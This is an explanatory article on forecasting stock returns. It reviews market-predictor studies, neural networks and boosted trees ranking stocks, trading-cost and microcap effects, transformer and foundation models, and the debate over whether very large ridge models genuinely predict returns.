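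Readers can use the same arithmetic to spot results that are too good to be true. A monthly R² of 10% would raise the expected return more than ninefold. Campbell and Thompson write that regressions with a large R² "would be too profitable to believe". The highest plausible R² is even lower for daily forecasts, because S² is smaller over shorter periods. Campbell and Thompson's annual Sharpe ratio of 0.374 implies a daily S² of about 0.056%, so a daily R² of 0.1% would nearly triple the expected return before costs.

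A forecast can be valuable yet too weak for a test to detect, so a researcher with one index can miss a useful forecast or mistake luck for skill. Sitaula and Opitz's confidence interval is too wide to exclude a daily R² of 0.1%. Hit rates have the same problem. If forecasts and returns are normally distributed around zero, a monthly R² of 0.5% corresponds to a hit rate of about 52%, and reliably distinguishing that from guessing would take more than a century of monthly forecasts.

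### Most predictors of the whole market fail

Welch and Goyal tested whether variables other economists had proposed could predict the equity premium, the return on the S&P 500 minus the short-term interest rate. Each year, they fitted a regression to the data available at the time, forecast the following year's premium and compared that forecast with the historical average. Their data start as early as 1872 for some variables and end in 2005. The R² figures below are adjusted for the number of coefficients in each regression. "In-sample" means that the regression was fitted and evaluated on the same years.

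| Predictor | In-sample R² (%) | Out-of-sample R² (%) | Out-of-sample R², last 30 years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends relative to price | 0.49 | −2.06 | −15.14 |
| Earnings relative to price | 1.08 | −1.78 | −5.98 |
| Book value relative to market value | 3.20 | −1.72 | −29.31 |
| Net issues of new shares | 8.15 | −5.07 | −8.63 |
| Shares as a proportion of all new securities | 9.15 | 2.04 | −15.33 |
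| Nearly all predictors together | 13.81 | −139.03 | – |

The regression that combined the predictors had the best fit in the table but by far the worst forecasts. Its typical error was about 6 percentage points a year larger than that of the historical average. It overfitted because it had more coefficients than the data could support, which is also a problem with large networks.

Only one predictor in the table, the proportion of shares among new securities, beat the historical average over the full test period. Its success came from the years around the 1973–75 oil shock, and it did badly over the last 30 years. A measure based on consumption, wealth and income seemed to do far better, with an out-of-sample R² of 16.78%, but only because it was calculated using later data. With only the data available at the time, its R² was −4.33%.

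Campbell and Thompson replied that investors wouldn't follow a regression blindly. A regression on a short history might imply that shares return less when they are cheap relative to earnings. An investor who found this absurd would ignore the coefficient, and would also ignore a forecast that shares will do worse than cash. When Campbell and Thompson set such coefficients and forecasts to zero, the results almost always improved.

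The forecasts improved further when economic theory supplied the coefficients. For example, if dividends grow at a steady rate, the expected return is the dividend yield plus that growth rate, so no regression is needed. For the valuation ratios that Campbell and Thompson tested, the monthly out-of-sample R² ranged from −0.66% to 0.32% with ordinary regressions, and from 0.24% to 0.97% with coefficients fixed by theory. The improvement from estimating fewer coefficients suggests a risk in training a network with thousands of weights on one index.

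Researchers also disagreed about what a failed test means. In an earlier draft, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, Campbell and Thompson showed that a genuine, stable predictor can easily do badly for a long time. Welch and Goyal accepted that out-of-sample tests can miss real effects, but argued that this didn't explain their results. If the problem were a shortage of data, forecasts should improve as the history grows, but most of the predictors they tested did well early and badly later. This suggests that the relationships had changed or had never existed.

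Newer predictors have a similar record. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) added 29 variables from 26 papers published after the original study and extended the data through 2021. More than a third of the new variables no longer had any significant relationship with returns, even in-sample. Half of the rest performed poorly out-of-sample, and only a few variables still did reasonably well.

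In the working-paper version, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, which uses data to 2020, out-of-sample R² varied widely and was negative in 38 of 54 tests. Some of the tests used the same variable over different periods. The best result was 16.68%, for annual forecasts based on companies' accruals, the part of reported profit that they haven't yet received in cash. With this many tests, a few good results could be luck, although accruals also did well over the other period, with an R² of 12.49%. The consumption measure that had once looked promising had an R² of −11.57%.

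## Evidence from thousands of stocks

The American data that Gu and colleagues used contain more than 6,200 stocks in an average month, so 30 years supply over two million monthly returns, compared with 360 for a single index. Another advantage of ranking the stocks against each other is that the result doesn't depend on the movement that all stocks share. If one stock falls by 4% and another by 6% in a month when the market falls by 5%, the ranking is correct if it placed the first above the second, whereas a forecast of the index is correct only if it predicted the fall.

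Averaging over many stocks can make a weak ranking useful. Suppose stocks in the top tenth of a ranking earn, on average, one percentage point a month more than those in the bottom tenth, and each stock's return also has noise with a standard deviation of 15 points. A stock from the top tenth then beats one from the bottom tenth in only 52% of months. If the noise is independent across stocks, the average of 600 top stocks beats the average of 600 bottom stocks in 88% of months, because averaging cuts the noise in the difference from 21 points to 0.9.

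Real portfolios are much noisier than that, because the companies at one end of a ranking often share traits such as small size or heavy debt.

### From a ranking to a portfolio

With thousands of stocks, a long–short investor usually buys the top tenth of the ranking and sells short the bottom tenth, with equal amounts of money on each side. An investor who puts $1 million on each side makes $12,000 if the top tenth rises by 1.5% and the bottom tenth by 0.3%. If a market fall lowers every return by five percentage points, the investor loses $35,000 on the purchases and gains $47,000 on the short sales, again making $12,000.

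The result depends on how the investor divides the money within each side. Equal weighting puts the same amount into every stock, while value weighting puts in amounts proportional to each company's market value. If a $90 billion company returns 1% and a $10 billion company returns 11%, the equal-weighted return is 6% and the value-weighted return is 2%. Equal weighting therefore gives very small companies a far larger share of the portfolio than they have of the market.

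### The founding study

Gu and colleagues gave their models 920 inputs for each stock. Of these, 846 (94 × 9) came from 94 characteristics, such as company size, recent returns and trading volume, each used both alone and multiplied by each of eight measures of the economy and the market as a whole. The other 74 were industry indicators. Each month they replaced the value of every characteristic with the stock's rank on it, scaled from −1 to 1, to limit the influence of extreme values. To avoid using accounts before investors could have read them, they delayed quarterly figures by at least four months and annual figures by at least six.

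Gu and colleagues trained five feedforward networks. The smallest had one hidden layer of 32 units. Each deeper network added a layer half the size of the previous one, so the deepest had layers of 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 units. The three-layer network had about 30,000 weights, nearly all between the inputs and the first layer. The researchers stopped training when the validation error began to rise, and averaged the forecasts of networks with different random starting weights.

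They first trained on data from 1957–1974, chose settings on data from 1975–1986 and tested on 1987. Every year until the last test year, 2016, they retrained with one more year of training data and moved the 12-year validation period forward by a year.

For comparison, they tested several simpler models:

- An elastic net is a linear regression with a penalty that shrinks its coefficients and sets many of them to zero.
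- Principal components regression first condenses the inputs into a small number of combinations.
- A generalised linear model fits a curve to each input but doesn't let one input change the effect of another.
- Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left.

The R² figures below compare each monthly forecast with a forecast of zero. Using each company's past average return as the comparison would have raised every R² by about three percentage points, because that average is such a poor forecast. The portfolios are value-weighted, and their returns are before trading costs.

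| Model | R², all stocks (%) | R², largest 1,000 (%) | Long–short return (% a month) | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, all 920 inputs | −3.46 | −11.28 | – | – |
| Regression, 3 inputs | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Elastic net | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Principal components regression | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| Generalised linear model | 0.19 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.76 |
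| Random forest | 0.33 | 0.63 | 1.62 | 0.98 |
| Boosted trees | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Network, 1 hidden layer | 0.33 | 0.49 | 1.81 | 1.17 |
| Network, 3 hidden layers | 0.40 | 0.70 | 2.12 | 1.20 |
| Network, 4 hidden layers | 0.39 | 0.67 | 2.26 | 1.35 |
| Network, 5 hidden layers | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.97 | 1.15 |

The three-layer network had the highest R², and the four-layer network had the most profitable portfolio. R² is slightly misleading here because predicting that shares rise on average improves it somewhat but doesn't help rank the shares. The portfolio results are a better test of the ranking.

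Gu and colleagues also added up the stock forecasts to predict the S&P 500. The three-layer network had a monthly R² of 1.80%, compared with −0.22% for the three-input regression. Many direct forecasts of the market had failed, so this result is impressive, but it is based on only 360 monthly returns of one index and is much less certain than the results for individual stocks.

### What the networks added

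The three-input regression used company size, the ratio of book value to market value, and momentum (the return over most of the past year). An ordinary regression on all 920 inputs overfitted badly. Condensing those inputs before running the regression gave an R² of 0.26%, compared with 0.16% for the three-input regression and 0.40% for the three-layer network. So a little under half of the network's improvement over the three-input regression can be achieved without a network, by using more inputs and condensing them to avoid overfitting.

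Gu and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Letting each input have a curved effect didn't help much, since the generalised linear model had an R² of only 0.19%. Trees and networks, which allow interactions, did better. In the three-layer network, for example, stocks tended to recover after a bad month, most strongly among small companies. Among large companies, the reversal was mainly a decline after a good month. A linear model without interaction terms has to use the same slope for both groups.

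The statistical evidence for this last step is weaker than it looks in the table. A Diebold–Mariano test comparing the three-layer network with principal components regression gives a statistic of 1.19, well below the usual threshold of 1.96. The statistic is 2.13 when the network is compared with the three-input regression.

Gu and colleagues measured each input's importance by setting it to zero and seeing how far R² fell. The most important inputs were recent price movements, especially the past month's return and momentum. Measures of how easily a stock trades, including company size and trading volume, came next, followed by measures of risk such as volatility. This ranking was broadly similar across all the models. As a check, Gu and colleagues added five inputs of pure noise, which ranked among the least important.

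Investors in 1987 would not have known which characteristics later research would identify as useful. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) therefore built strategies from a broad set of accounting signals instead of only those already known to be successful. The strategies still made statistically significant profits, but much smaller ones than earlier studies had reported.

### How much depends on small and distressed companies

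In Gu and colleagues' study, the networks' R² was higher for the largest 1,000 companies than for all stocks, which suggests that the networks were not just finding patterns in tiny, rarely traded shares. But the four-layer network's Sharpe ratio was 2.45 with equal weighting and 1.35 with value weighting, so much of the profit came from small companies.

Both can be true because small companies' returns vary more. If a small stock's monthly return has a standard deviation of 20 points, an R² of 0.45% means the predictable part has a standard deviation of 20 × √0.0045 = 1.3 points. For a large stock with a standard deviation of 9 points, an R² of 0.70% gives only 0.75 points. The forecast explains a larger share of the large stock's variation, but there is less money to make from it.

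Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2019), in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, tested how much of the three-layer network's profit remains among stocks that are easier to trade, using a test period from 1987 to 2017. The table, from their *Internet Appendix to Machine Learning versus Economic Restrictions*, shows monthly returns on equal-weighted long–short portfolios. The adjusted returns exclude the part explained by six known patterns: the market's overall return, company size, value, profitability, investment and momentum.

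| Stocks included | Network (%) | Network, adjusted (%) | Regression (%) | Regression, adjusted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.47 | 2.24 | 1.22 | 1.55 |
| Without the smallest companies | 1.24 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Companies with a credit rating | 1.37 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Rated companies, without downgrades | 0.67 | −0.03 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Removing the smallest companies, or microcaps, halved the network's return and cut its adjusted return by 84%. The network still earned more than twice as much as the regression, but its adjusted return was no longer higher than the regression's. So among larger companies, most of the network's profit came from patterns an investor could have exploited with simpler rules.

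The last row removes companies from 12 months before a credit downgrade until 12 months after it. Nobody could have followed that rule at the time, because it requires knowing about downgrades a year ahead. But the row does show that much of the profit came from companies whose finances were deteriorating, and their shares are often expensive to sell short.

Machine learning looks better when returns are value-weighted. The regression earned 0.08% a month across all stocks, while the machine-learning methods earned between 0.95% and 2.18%, according to Advisor Perspectives' *The Promise of Machine Learning* (2023). But the machine-learning methods still depended on difficult stocks. finews.asia reports that their adjusted returns fell by 62% without microcaps, 68% without unrated companies and 80% without distressed ones. Older methods lost a similar proportion of their profits, according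 to Advisor Perspectives, so this weakness isn't specific to networks.

The network also did better when its training data matched the stocks in the portfolio. When Avramov and colleagues retrained it without microcaps, its return on the remaining stocks rose from 1.24% to 1.51% a month, and its adjusted return rose from 0.35% to 0.66%. A network trained on all stocks with equal weight probably uses much of its capacity on the smallest companies because there are so many of them.

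### Turnover and trading costs

A stock ranking can change a lot from one month to the next, especially if it relies on recent returns. Turnover measures how much an investor has to trade to follow it. Gu and colleagues report turnover of between 110% and 130% a month for the networks' portfolios, compared with 23% for a portfolio based on company size alone and 173% for one based on the past month's return.

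Suppose an investor holds $1 million of stocks long and $1 million short, and replaces 60% of each side every month. On the long side, the investor sells $600,000 of shares and buys $600,000 of others. The short side needs the same amount of trading, so the total is $2.4 million a month. At 0.5 cents per dollar traded, this costs $12,000 a month.

The next table applies this turnover to two of the returns that Avramov and colleagues report for the network. The trading costs are illustrative and include fees, market impact and half the gap between buying and selling prices.

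| Stocks included | Monthly profit before costs | After costs of 0.1% | After costs of 0.5% | After costs of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $24,700 | $22,300 | $12,700 | $700 |
| Without the smallest companies | $12,430 | $10,030 | $430 | −$11,570 |

The two rows shouldn't have the same trading cost. Shares in very small companies are expensive to trade, so the portfolio with the highest gross return is also likely to have the highest costs. The investor would also pay fees to borrow the shares sold short. A larger fund's orders would move prices more, so its costs would be a higher percentage of the amount traded.

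Avramov and colleagues found that reasonable trading costs further reduced machine learning's performance, because the strategies required high turnover and, in some cases, extreme positions. Cheng told finews.asia that an average investor would struggle to earn a meaningful risk-adjusted return after costs. But the study found that the strategies had low downside risk and that their purchases were profitable, including in recent years, which matters to the many funds that cannot sell short. Funds can trade less by ignoring small changes in the ranking, although they then hold some stocks based on outdated forecasts.

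### Transformers that compare stocks

The networks in Gu and colleagues' study forecast each stock from its own characteristics and general economic conditions. *Artificial Intelligence Asset Pricing Models* (Kelly, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2025) uses a transformer, whose attention weights also link each stock to the others. This could help when a characteristic is a noisy measure of value. If a bank's ratio of book value to market value is 0.9 and a similar bank's is 0.5, attention weights of 0.6 on the first and 0.4 on the second give a combined ratio of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. The transformer learns which stocks to treat as similar, adds the combined information to the original data and passes the result through an ordinary feedforward network. It repeats these steps ten times.

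The output is a portfolio rather than a set of return forecasts. Kelly and colleagues trained it to minimise the average of

(1 − portfolio return)²,

which they show is equivalent to looking for the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio. Their data cover American stocks from 1963 to 2022, with 132 characteristics for each. They trained on the previous five years, tested on the next month, then moved forward a month and trained again.

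| Model | Sharpe ratio, 1968–2022 | Sharpe ratio, after 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Six standard factors | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Linear model, 132 characteristics | 3.60 | 2.03 |
| Wide network with one hidden layer | 3.91 | 2.42 |
| Feedforward network with four hidden layers | 4.31 | 3.07 |
| Transformer | 4.57 | 3.37 |

The largest improvement came from using many stock characteristics, which even a linear model could do. Deeper networks improved results further, and attention added another 0.26 to the Sharpe ratio. The difference between the transformer and the feedforward network was statistically significant.

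An investor is unlikely to earn a Sharpe ratio of 4.57 in practice. If annual returns were normally distributed, a strategy with that ratio would lose money in about one year out of every 400,000. The figures don't deduct trading costs. Kelly and colleagues also found that models trained on all stocks performed much like models trained only on very small companies, and that every model performed worse after 2002.

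The results for very large companies are more informative for an investor with a lot of money. Among companies above the 80th percentile of size on the New York Stock Exchange, the transformer's Sharpe ratio was 1.84, compared with 1.05 to 1.18 for the other machine-learning models. These stocks are cheap to trade, so more of the advantage might remain after trading costs. Comparing stocks with each other seems to have helped most where forecasting from a company's own characteristics worked least well.

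Adding blocks raised the transformer's Sharpe ratio from 3.8 with one block to 4.6 with ten (about a million weights). Gu and colleagues, by contrast, found no improvement in R² beyond three hidden layers. Researchers disagree about when larger models forecast better.

### Pretrained time-series models

Language models learn from enormous collections of text before being adapted to particular tasks. Developers train time-series foundation models in a similar way on many kinds of numerical series, hoping the models will learn patterns that also occur in new series.

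Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, tested this on 34 years of daily stock returns from 94 countries and regions. They used the public models unchanged, trained them further on financial data (fine-tuning), and trained the same designs from scratch on financial data alone. They compared the models mainly with CatBoost, a boosted-tree program. The results below are for American stocks, using the past 512 days of returns as input and equal-weighted portfolios that trade every day. Chronos is one of the best-known foundation models.

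| Model | R² (%) | Annual return before costs (%) | Sharpe ratio before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.03 | 46.98 | 6.39 |
| Chronos, unchanged | −1.37 | 20.17 | 2.92 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | −1.89 | Near zero | 0.07 at best |
| Chronos, trained on financial data only | Below CatBoost | 36.84 | 5.42 |

General pretraining didn't transfer well. With only five days of returns as input, the unchanged version of Chronos had an R² of −46.86%, meaning its squared error was about 47% larger than the comparison forecast's. Some other public models ranked stocks much better with long inputs, but none did so consistently. Training from scratch on financial data closed most of the gap with CatBoost in the portfolio test, so the transformer design was not the main problem.

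CatBoost's results illustrate the difference between forecasting returns and ranking stocks. Its R² was slightly negative and it predicted the direction correctly only about 51% of the time, yet its portfolio had a very high Sharpe ratio before costs.

Because these strategies trade daily, trading costs can erase their profits. A return of 46.98% a year is about 0.19% per trading day. If trading costs 0.2% of the amount traded, an investor with $1 million in long positions and $1 million in short positions could trade only about $930,000 a day before costs used up the profit. Rahimikia and colleagues found that some strategies still had positive Sharpe ratios at costs of 0.2%, but every strategy in their cost tables lost money at 0.4%.

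*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) reports results more favourable to general pretraining. Among the models trained from scratch, only KAN, a network that learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight, consistently reached the top group. The study and the one by Rahimikia and colleagues had different forecasting targets, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

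Rahimikia and colleagues also tested models in Hong Kong, Taiwan, South Korea, Germany, the United Kingdom, India and Australia. Performance was sensitive to both market conditions and trading costs. Training on global data often helped the foundation models, but it didn't consistently help conventional models and sometimes made their portfolios worse. These tests provide useful evidence from outside the United States, but they aren't a replication of Gu and colleagues' study, because the models forecast from past returns rather than a broad set of company characteristics.

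### Networks and boosted trees on the same data

Networks have not consistently beaten boosted trees. In Gu and colleagues' data, the three-layer network had an R² of 0.40%, against 0.34% for boosted trees, but the difference was not statistically significant (Diebold–Mariano statistic of 0.21). When they chose the model with the best validation results for each test year, they chose boosted trees in six of the 30 years.

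The networks did better in the portfolio test, where all five had value-weighted Sharpe ratios between 1.15 and 1.35, compared with 0.81 for boosted trees and 0.98 for the random forest. With 30 years of returns, the standard error of each ratio is about 0.18. The gap between the best network and boosted trees is therefore hard to explain by luck alone, though picking the best of five networks exaggerates it. The gap between the weakest network and the random forest could easily be due to chance.

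The order was reversed when daily returns were the only input. Among Rahimikia and colleagues' conventional models, which included neural networks, the boosted-tree model CatBoost had the highest Sharpe ratio with inputs of 21, 252 and 512 days. One foundation model, TimesFM, reached 7.62 with the longest input, above CatBoost's 6.39. But TimesFM was trained on global returns and company characteristics, and CatBoost only on American data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the network from that of the extra data. Kelly and colleagues did not test boosted trees.

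Gu and colleagues also averaged the portfolios of 11 machine-learning methods, including linear models, trees and networks. The combination had an R² of 0.43% and an equal-weighted Sharpe ratio of 2.49, both slightly higher than those of any single method. Its value-weighted Sharpe ratio was 1.33, just below the best network's 1.35.

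## Whether larger models forecast better

Adding layers kept improving the transformer in the previous section but soon stopped improving Gu and colleagues' networks. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2022, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024), Kelly, Malamud and Zhou claim that forecasts should keep improving as a model grows, even when it has far more parameters than observations. In their most extreme test, they fitted 12,000 coefficients to 12 monthly returns.

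Kelly and colleagues start from the fact that nobody knows the true relationship between economic conditions and returns. A small model is easy to estimate but probably misrepresents that relationship. A large model can approximate it more closely, but its coefficients are harder to estimate. They prove that, with the right amount of shrinkage, the benefit of the closer approximation outweighs the added difficulty of estimation, so both the Sharpe ratio and the out-of-sample R² rise as the model includes more features. The proof assumes, among other things, that the relationship never changes. In their slides, *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou advise readers to "use the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of features.

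### Random Fourier features

Kelly and colleagues used random Fourier features to vary the size of a model without adding new data. The computer draws a random weight for each input, multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products and doubles the sum. The sine and cosine of the result are two new features. For example, with inputs of 0.5 and −1 and random weights of 0.8 and 0.3, the sum is 0.5 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.1. Doubling gives 0.2, and the features are sin(0.2) = 0.20 and cos(0.2) = 0.98. Repeating this with 6,000 sets of random weights turns 15 inputs into 12,000 features. The forecast is a weighted sum of the features, and a regression chooses those weights.

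A random-feature model is a feedforward network with one very wide hidden layer whose incoming weights keep their random starting values. With enough random units, it can approximate any smooth function. Mathematicians have shown that very wide networks trained by gradient descent behave much like regressions on fixed features, which makes random features a convenient stand-in for those networks in theoretical work. The match is weaker for networks of ordinary size. Unlike a random-feature model, Gu and colleagues' networks could adjust their first layer to pick out useful combinations of inputs.

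### Ridge regression

With 12 returns and 12,000 coefficients, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly. For example, if there is only one return, of 2%, and two features, both equal to 1, any two coefficients that add up to 2 fit it exactly. But different pairs of coefficients give different forecasts when the features change to 1.2 and 0.8.

| Coefficients | Sum of squared coefficients | Next forecast (%) |
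|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 5 and −3 | 34 | 3.6 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2.0 |

Ridge regression chooses the coefficients that minimise

average squared error + z × (sum of squared coefficients),

where z is a penalty set by the researcher. If z is almost zero, the method is called ridgeless regression, and it picks 1 and 1, the smallest coefficients that fit perfectly. If z is 2, it picks 0.5 and 0.5. The fitted return is then 1% instead of 2%, so the model no longer fits the training data exactly, but it also reacts less to noise.

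### Double descent

Ridgeless regression does worst when the number of features is close to the number of observations. Only one set of coefficients then fits the data exactly, and these coefficients are often huge and offset each other. With many more features, the regression can fit the data equally well using many small coefficients. As features are added, the forecast error can therefore fall, rise to a peak and fall again, a pattern called double descent.

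The table shows how much error comes from fitting noise in 12 monthly observations, as a multiple of the noise variance. If c is the number of features per observation, this error is c/(1 − c) when c is below 1 and 1/(c − 1) when c is above 1. These formulas assume ridgeless regression, uncorrelated features and large samples, so they are only a rough guide for 12 observations.

| Features | Features per observation | Extra error |
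|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 11 |
| 13 | 1.08 | 12 |
| 24 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 120 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 12,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

None of the features in this table has any predictive power. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) stress in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* that the second descent in error still occurs because the model's coefficients shrink and its forecasts become less extreme. A falling error is therefore not evidence that a larger model has found a predictive pattern.

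Kelly and colleagues' theory assumes a real relationship between the predictors and returns, but even then, part of the benefit of larger models comes from less volatile forecasts. In their simplest ridgeless example, the average profit from trading on the forecasts stops growing once the features outnumber the observations, but the Sharpe ratio keeps rising because the volatility of those profits falls.

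### The 12-month test

Kelly and colleagues forecast the monthly return of the American stock market from 1930 to 2020, using the previous month's return and 14 of the predictors that Welch and Goyal had tested. Each month, they trained the model on the latest 12 months of data and took a position proportional to the forecast. They repeated the test with 1,000 sets of random weights and averaged the results.

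The information ratio in the table is like a Sharpe ratio, but it includes only the return that market exposure doesn't explain. Heavy shrinkage means z = 1,000.

| Model | R² (%) | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio | Worst month (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 inputs, ridgeless | −9,764 | −0.11 | −0.16 | −98.5 |
| 15 inputs, heavy shrinkage | −3.8 | 0.46 | 0.33 | −2.4 |
| 12,000 features, heavy shrinkage | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.31 | −1.2 |

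Shrinkage accounted for nearly all of the improvement in the Sharpe ratio, and the 12,000 features added only 0.01. But the features reduced the worst loss, and the large model had an information ratio of 0.26 against the linear one (t = 2.5), so the two strategies differed. The large model also cut its position before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period.

The strategy did no better than holding the market, which had a Sharpe ratio of 0.51 from 1931 to 2020, according to Guo and colleagues. But an investor could have combined the two. Because the strategy had an information ratio of 0.31, the best fixed mix would have had a Sharpe ratio of √(0.51² + 0.31²) = 0.60 before trading costs.

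The result was still surprising because many of the inputs, such as the ratio of dividends to prices, barely change in a year, and economists had struggled to find reliable relationships in decades of data.

### Nagel's momentum explanation

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that the model found no relationship in those 12 months. He starts from the fact that in ridgeless regression, the forecast is a weighted sum of the training returns whenever features outnumber observations. With a 12-month window, the 12,000 coefficients therefore reduce to 12 weights, one for each past return.

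Those weights depend on how closely each past month resembles the current one. With enough random Fourier features, the similarity of two months is approximately exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between their original inputs. Similarity falls from 0.84 at a distance of 0.3 to 0.49 at a distance of 0.6.

Most of the inputs change slowly, so the most similar months are usually the most recent ones. The forecast therefore gives the most weight to recent returns, which produces a momentum strategy that buys after the market has risen. When the inputs are more volatile, the distances between months grow, the weights shrink and the strategy takes smaller positions. This could explain why it takes smaller positions before recessions, even if it cannot predict them.

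This argument does not depend on whether momentum is profitable. A 12-month window gives the method almost nothing to compare except the recent past, whereas with several decades of data it could find distant months that resembled the present and use what happened next to make its forecast. Nagel concludes that the strategy made money because momentum happened to work in American data, mostly before the 1970s.

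The similarity formula isn't exact here, because Kelly and colleagues rescaled the features within each training window. Fallahgoul (2025) proves in *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance* that this rescaling changes the measure of similarity. Nagel adjusted the formula for the rescaling and got forecasts that had a correlation of 0.93 with the original model's.

Nagel then built a momentum rule by hand. It gives the latest monthly return a weight of 12/78, the one before it 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the total by the recent variance of the inputs. This rule had an information ratio of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the ridgeless model with 12,000 features. After Nagel removed the part of the model's return that the rule could explain, the remainder had an information ratio of 0.10, with a t-statistic of 0.9.

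Two further experiments tested whether the model was learning. In the first, Nagel added an artificial component to returns that made them tend to reverse, so a momentum strategy would lose money. A model that learned from the data should have changed its behaviour or at least stopped betting. Nagel's model kept following momentum and had an information ratio of −0.19. The t-statistic was only −1.8, but the size of the loss is less informative than the model's weights on past returns, which stayed positive.

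In the second experiment, Nagel randomly flipped the signs of the monthly surprises in each input. This destroyed most of the information about future returns but preserved the inputs' slow movement and changing volatility. The information ratio barely fell, from 0.26 to 0.23. He acknowledges that the inputs' volatility might itself predict returns, so the experiment doesn't remove everything the model could have learned.

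He also calculated how much a model could learn from 12 observations. Even if a researcher had 12,000 independent features that together predicted returns perfectly, a ridgeless model trained on 12 months of data would have an annual Sharpe ratio of only about 0.10, because 12 observations reveal only 12 of the 12,000 directions in which the features can vary. With a realistic amount of noise, the ratio falls to 0.017. He spread the predictive power evenly over all the features, and a model could learn more if that power were concentrated in a few strong combinations of them. The calculation therefore makes Kelly and colleagues' explanation less plausible without ruling it out.

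### Collapse to the historical average

Guo and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, based on the intercept, the constant term in a regression, which Kelly and colleagues had left out. Ridge regression normally shrinks the other coefficients but not the intercept, so as the penalty grows, the forecast approaches the average return in the training data. Guo and colleagues prove that if the features have no predictive power, the best penalty is infinite and the best large model forecasts that average.

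In this test, the historical average covers only the last 12 months, so it is also a basic momentum signal. Elmore and Strauss (2025) found in *Is Complexity Virtuous?* that forecasts from random Fourier features with a large penalty had a 97.5% correlation with that average.

The results below from Guo and colleagues cover 1931 to 2020. The first t-statistic tests whether the strategy earned anything beyond what its exposure to the market explains. The second also accounts for the 12-month average. Centring means subtracting each feature's average over the training window.

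| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | t, beyond the market | t, beyond the market and the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month average | 0.43 | 2.70 | – |
| 12,000 features with intercept, ridgeless | 0.45 | 3.18 | 1.46 |
| 12,000 features with intercept, z = 1,000 | 0.45 | 2.91 | 1.16 |
| No intercept, features not centred, z = 1,000 | 0.46 | 3.02 | 1.81 |
| No intercept, centred features, z = 1,000 | 0.12 | 1.15 | 1.14 |

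The fourth row follows Kelly and colleagues' design. Guo and colleagues attribute its success to the many features that hardly change within a year. If a feature is always close to 0.98, its coefficient works almost like an intercept, so the model can reproduce the average return indirectly. Centring prevents this by making every feature average zero. The Sharpe ratio then falls from 0.46 to 0.12, which suggests that changes in the features within the window contributed little.

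The 12-month average doesn't fully explain the strategy's returns in the original design, though. The correlation between the two sets of returns was only 0.50, and the t-statistic of 1.81 is not far below the usual threshold. The average explains the versions with an intercept much better, with correlations of 0.86 or higher.

Guo and colleagues also replaced the features with blocks from randomly chosen periods, so that they no longer matched the returns. The average Sharpe ratio was 0.43, the same as with the real features. This shows that the features added nothing in the version with an intercept, which can use the 12-month average whatever the features are, but it doesn't directly test Kelly and colleagues' design.

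Both sides of the debate find weaker results in recent decades. Kelly and colleagues report information ratios from 1975 to 2020 that are about half those of the earlier period. In Guo and colleagues' version with z = 1,000, the t-statistic for performance beyond the market fell from 3.32 before 1975 to 0.92 afterwards.

### Effective degrees of freedom

A model with 12,000 heavily shrunken coefficients may be less flexible than one with 15 free coefficients. Effective degrees of freedom measure this flexibility by how strongly the fitted values respond to changes in the observed returns. For ridge regression with an intercept, the formula is

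1 + Σ dⱼ / (dⱼ + z),

where dⱼ is the variance of the features along their j-th independent direction, and the 1 is for the intercept. Suppose there are three directions with variances of 10, 1 and 0.1. With no penalty, each counts fully and the total is 4. With z = 1, the total is 1 + 0.91 + 0.50 + 0.09 = 2.5. The penalty almost removes the weakest direction but hardly affects the strongest. With an enormous penalty, only the intercept is left and the total is 1.

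A model fitted to 12 observations can't have more than 12 effective degrees of freedom, however many features it uses. When Guo and colleagues chose the penalty each month using only past data, the median effective degrees of freedom were 2.49 for 12-month windows, 20.91 for 60-month windows and 40.84 for 120-month windows. For the 12-month window, the procedure picked the largest available penalty in 48% of months, which effectively switched the features off. But it scored each penalty by its error in a single month, so the choice was very noisy.

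### Kelly and Malamud's reply

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (revised November 2025), Kelly and Malamud reply that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They distinguish nominal complexity (the number of parameters) from effective complexity (the flexibility that remains after shrinkage).

This distinction allows a strong defence of large models. Shrinkage is supposed to reduce a model's effective degrees of freedom, so a low number is not an objection to a large model. Someone who picks two predictors by hand has about as many degrees of freedom as Guo and colleagues' median model, but has to guess which two matter and whether their effects are linear. A ridge model with thousands of features spreads the same flexibility over many possible shapes for those effects.

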